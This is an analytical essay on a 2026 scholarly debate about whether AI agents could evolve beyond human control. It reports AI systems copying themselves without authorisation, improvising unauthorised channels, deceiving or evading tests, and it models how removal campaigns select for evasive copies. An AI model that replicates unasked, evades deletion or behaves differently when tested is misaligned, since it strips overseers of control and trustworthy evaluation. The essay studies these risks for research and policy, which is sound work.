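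That answers the point about criminals, who choose a trait deliberately. It works less well where people cannot see what they are selecting. Someone who keeps using whichever chatbot feels most rewarding may be selecting for flattery without knowing it. Spore.fun also fits neither category neatly. Its agents reproduced when their tokens sold well, so traders determined which agents could reproduce, but few traders were trying to breed agents, and the developers kept an off switch.

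Müller and colleagues' second objection is that developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape. Farmers bred cattle for milk and sugar beet for sugar, and neither trait helps with escaping from a farm. Boudry answers that decades of breeding chess programs for strength have made them unbeatable but no harder to control.

Chess programs show that ability need not bring a motive to escape, but their ability is useful only in chess. An escaping agent would instead need to be able to find software flaws and carry out long plans. Claude's success rate in Palisade's experiment rose steeply over three releases, so the gap that Müller and colleagues worry about can narrow even if a model's motives stay the same.

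### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his criticisms into *Domesticated, not feral*, his July letter to PNAS. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended their estimate and argued that even breeding can go wrong.

Their reason is that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by behaviour alone, and behavioural tests miss rare failures. A model that fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing all of 10,000 tests. If it were then used a million times a day, it would fail about ten times a day. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, and the model would have to behave the same way in testing as in use.

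In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may not understand what they are selecting, but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. However, a dangerous dog can hurt only those near it, while a fault in a model is present in every copy. Selection also went wrong with OpenAI's research model, when training reinforced its habit of improvising unauthorised channels.

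The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that deception requires something that stands to gain from it. A moth's misleading wing pattern helps the moth's genes spread, but a language model's future copies do not depend on whom it fools. The model produces deceptive text because it learned from text that people wrote. *Instrumental succession* draws a similar contrast between human goals, which evolved to serve reproduction, and AI systems, which people engineered.

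But Boudry also writes that companies retrain models that appear deceptive. If so, deception that testers miss has a better chance of persisting than deception they catch. Ofria's test-evading programs in Avida evolved for a similar reason, although they had many more generations to do so.

Müller and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter whether deception comes from evolution or from training. In either case, it could give an agent influence over people, which might help the agent gain the ability to replicate with inherited differences. Selection would act from then on. This seems right for agents because their output includes commands, so an agent that copies itself while imitating a story about a rogue AI still leaves a working copy.

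As evidence that the threat is near, they cite the Fudan and Palisade experiments, which they say show unauthorised copying and self-replication without explicit prompting. Palisade's prompt told its agents to break in and install a copy, so that result is evidence that the agents can replicate, but not that they would do so unasked. The Fudan cases of unrequested copying support the argument better, but they took place in a test environment and did not lead to an evolving population.

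The two sides disagree less about policy than their rhetoric suggests. Müller and colleagues want human approval for replication and deployment, review of adapters and merged models, and routine tests that put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. They appeal to the precautionary principle that a lack of full certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. Boudry objects that this principle can do net harm by blocking useful technology, as he thinks it did with nuclear power. But he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, which would give up few of AI's benefits.

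### Does imperfect control breed evasion?

Müller and colleagues argue that imperfect containment undermines itself because the copies that survive a removal campaign are disproportionately those that can evade it, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. Boudry agrees that this would happen with feral AI. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports the recommendation that human control over AI reproduction be absolute and complete.

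Take a million copies, of which 1% are evasive. Each round of removal deletes 90% of the ordinary copies and 50% of the evasive ones. Suppose first that the survivors make no new copies:

| Rounds completed | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share | Population, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 100% |
| 1 | 99,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 9,900 | 2,500 | 20% | 1.2% |
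| 3 | 990 | 1,250 | 56% | 0.2% |

After three rounds, most of the survivors are evasive, as the argument predicts. But the number of evasive copies has fallen from 10,000 to 1,250, and the whole population is dying out.

Now let each survivor become g copies, counting itself, before the next round. The number of evasive copies changes by a factor of 0.5g per round, and the number of ordinary copies by 0.1g. Evasive copies therefore increase only if g is greater than 2, while ordinary copies would need g to be greater than 10. The evasive share after three rounds is 56% whatever g is, but the total varies enormously:

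| Copies from each survivor (g) | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,240 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 7,560 | 560 |
| 2 | 17,920 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 60,480 | 577,000 |

When g is 3, the population falls by 94% over the first four rounds, which defenders could easily mistake for success. The population then recovers and passes its original size after the twelfth round, by which time almost every copy is evasive.

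So imperfect control selects for evasion if copies inherit it, but it can still succeed. It has to leave even the most evasive type with, on average, less than one surviving successor per copy in each round. If a population doubles weekly, as in the earlier television-box example, a weekly removal round that caught half of the evasive copies would hold their number steady, and one that caught more would reduce it.

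A second defence that the evasive trait doesn't affect would also help. If it removed 70% of the copies that survived the first, only 15% of evasive copies would get through each round, and each survivor would have to become nearly seven to keep the number of copies steady. Evasion may also have drawbacks, such as slower copying. But every new copy is another chance for a more evasive variant to arise, and a variant that survived 80% of the time would need a g of only 1.25. Removing copies early, while there are few of them, therefore matters more than the simple model implies.

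### Facts and definitions

Some of the dispute would remain even if both sides had the same evidence:

| Issue | Müller and colleagues | Boudry | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people modify open-weight models | Resembles an ecosystem | Many breeders at work | Definition |
| Chatbots that maximise engagement | Selfish traits can return | Products that serve human motives | Definition |
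| A model's misleading output | Deception | The appearance of deception | Definition |
| Breeding for intelligence | Likely to weaken control | Creates no wish to escape | Fact |
| Uncontrolled evolution | Near enough for immediate regulation | Not on the verge | Fact |
| AI that goes feral | Could replace or dominate humans | A long arms race | Fact |

Even "domestication" has no settled meaning. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) say in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that none of the existing definitions reliably separates domestic populations from others, and that the usual view of domestication as human control over a species is too narrow. Calling AI domesticated therefore does not establish how much control people have over it. Establishing that requires looking at who can stop a given system from being copied.

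The factual disagreements matter more. Boudry thinks drives such as self-preservation would take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection to evolve. Simple exploitation can evolve much faster. Tierra's parasites appeared within a few million steps, which is roughly ten generations, since a full soup of 375 programs needed about 315,000 steps for every program to copy itself once. However, Tierra's rules made it unusually easy for parasitism to evolve.

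A reader's comment on Boudry's essay makes a better case for slow change. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, so AI bred for docility might stay docile for a while after escaping. How long depends on how much docility reduces reproduction. If one copy in a thousand lacks docility and therefore leaves 10% more offspring per generation, such copies make up half the population after about 72 generations. That would take over a year at one generation a week, or about three days at one an hour.

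Boudry also expects an arms race without a permanent winner, because decades of computer viruses have not led to catastrophe. But people wrote the new versions of those viruses, so that history shows only how defenders cope with human programmers.

Boudry adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This comparison fits AI as long as it depends on people for chips and electricity, because destroying its hosts would then destroy it too. The comparison would fit less well if AI could maintain its own hardware, because AI would then be a competitor to people rather than a parasite. Boudry notes that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but he expects domesticated AIs to oppose feral ones.

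### Could AI begin a major transition?

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could mark a new major transition in evolution. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith developed this concept in a 1995 book about the rare changes that gave life new kinds of inheritance and new levels of organisation. Genes joined into chromosomes, microbes merged into complex cells, cells formed multicellular organisms, and some insects formed societies. In many of these transitions, individuals that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger one that reproduced as a whole.

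Müller and colleagues see early signs of this in adapters and merged models, which could serve as a new kind of inheritance, and in teams of agents that work as units. They say AI has not yet crossed two thresholds, because people still maintain it and its evolution is not open-ended. For natural selection to act on teams, a team would also have to produce other teams with inherited differences. OpenAI's agents organised themselves for days, but their group did not do this.

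The new individual might instead include people. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026, *Comptes Rendus*) asks whether something that a lineage creates can become part of how that lineage reproduces. Most such creations, including tools and language, affect evolution without forming a new individual. Some become separate lineages, as when tumour cells in dogs and Tasmanian devils became contagious cancers that spread between animals and evolve on their own.

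Rainey describes three possible routes for AI:

1. Long-lived AI systems influence human affairs and improve through retraining but do not reproduce. They change which human traits or groups do well, without forming a new individual.
2. AI systems reproduce in lineages of their own and enter partnerships with people, somewhat as separate microbes merged to form complex cells.
3. Children receive AI systems from their parents as part of their development, so that a person and an AI form a pair that has a parent pair.

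The third route does not require AI to copy itself. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that someone need only transfer the algorithms from a parent's device to the child's. Selection would act on human-AI pairs if they differed, passed on their differences and left different numbers of children because of them. Rainey considered such transitions achievable in the near future. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, calls the question speculative.

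The difference in speed is a serious obstacle. A human generation lasts about 25 years, while companies replace their models every year or so, so a feature of a family's AI, such as its memories, would have to survive some 25 replacements before the child became a parent. A company could also give every family the same update, which would remove the differences that selection needs. On present evidence, Rainey's first route describes AI better than the other two.

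### What would favour each side

A controlled experiment could test whether deleting AI agents leads to agents that are better at evading deletion. Researchers could run a contained population of self-copying agents for many generations while automated defences deleted copies, and save samples from the beginning and the end. They would then place both samples in identical new networks. If the later agents survived longer and their copies inherited the advantage, selection for evasion would be the likely cause. If the advantage disappeared when the agents lost their inherited notes and code, the evolution would have occurred in those notes and code. The experiment would breed software that is hard to remove, so the researchers should give the agents a harmless task and use defences unlike those on real networks.

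Outside the laboratory, the clearest support for Müller and colleagues would be a lineage of agents that kept getting harder to remove after its operators had been arrested or lost access. Agents that kept improving while their operators were still active, as with Kimwolf, would not count. Boudry's view would gain support if escaped agents repeatedly died out, or persisted only where a person kept repairing them.

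Researchers could test these arguments on open-weight models, without waiting for agents to escape. Developers often record which earlier model they started from, so researchers could build family trees and measure which traits predict many descendants. If models that flatter users or evade filters left more descendants, even though the people modifying them said they wanted neither trait, that would support the claim that later selection can undo domestication. If reliable and obedient models left more descendants, that would support Boudry's account.

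If Boudry is right, AI companies' own models will remain controllable as they become more capable. He cites evidence that newer models score better on alignment tests. Behaviour in ordinary use would be stronger evidence, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. His view would gain support if the rate of unauthorised actions per hour of work fell over several generations of more capable agents, while a rise would suggest that breeding for ability is making agents harder to control, even if none ever copied itself.

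In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the evolvability of the whole system around a model, as well as the model's abilities. An assessor could measure how many copies appear without human approval, how much of a parent's acquired advantage its copies keep, and how long copies survive attempts to remove them.
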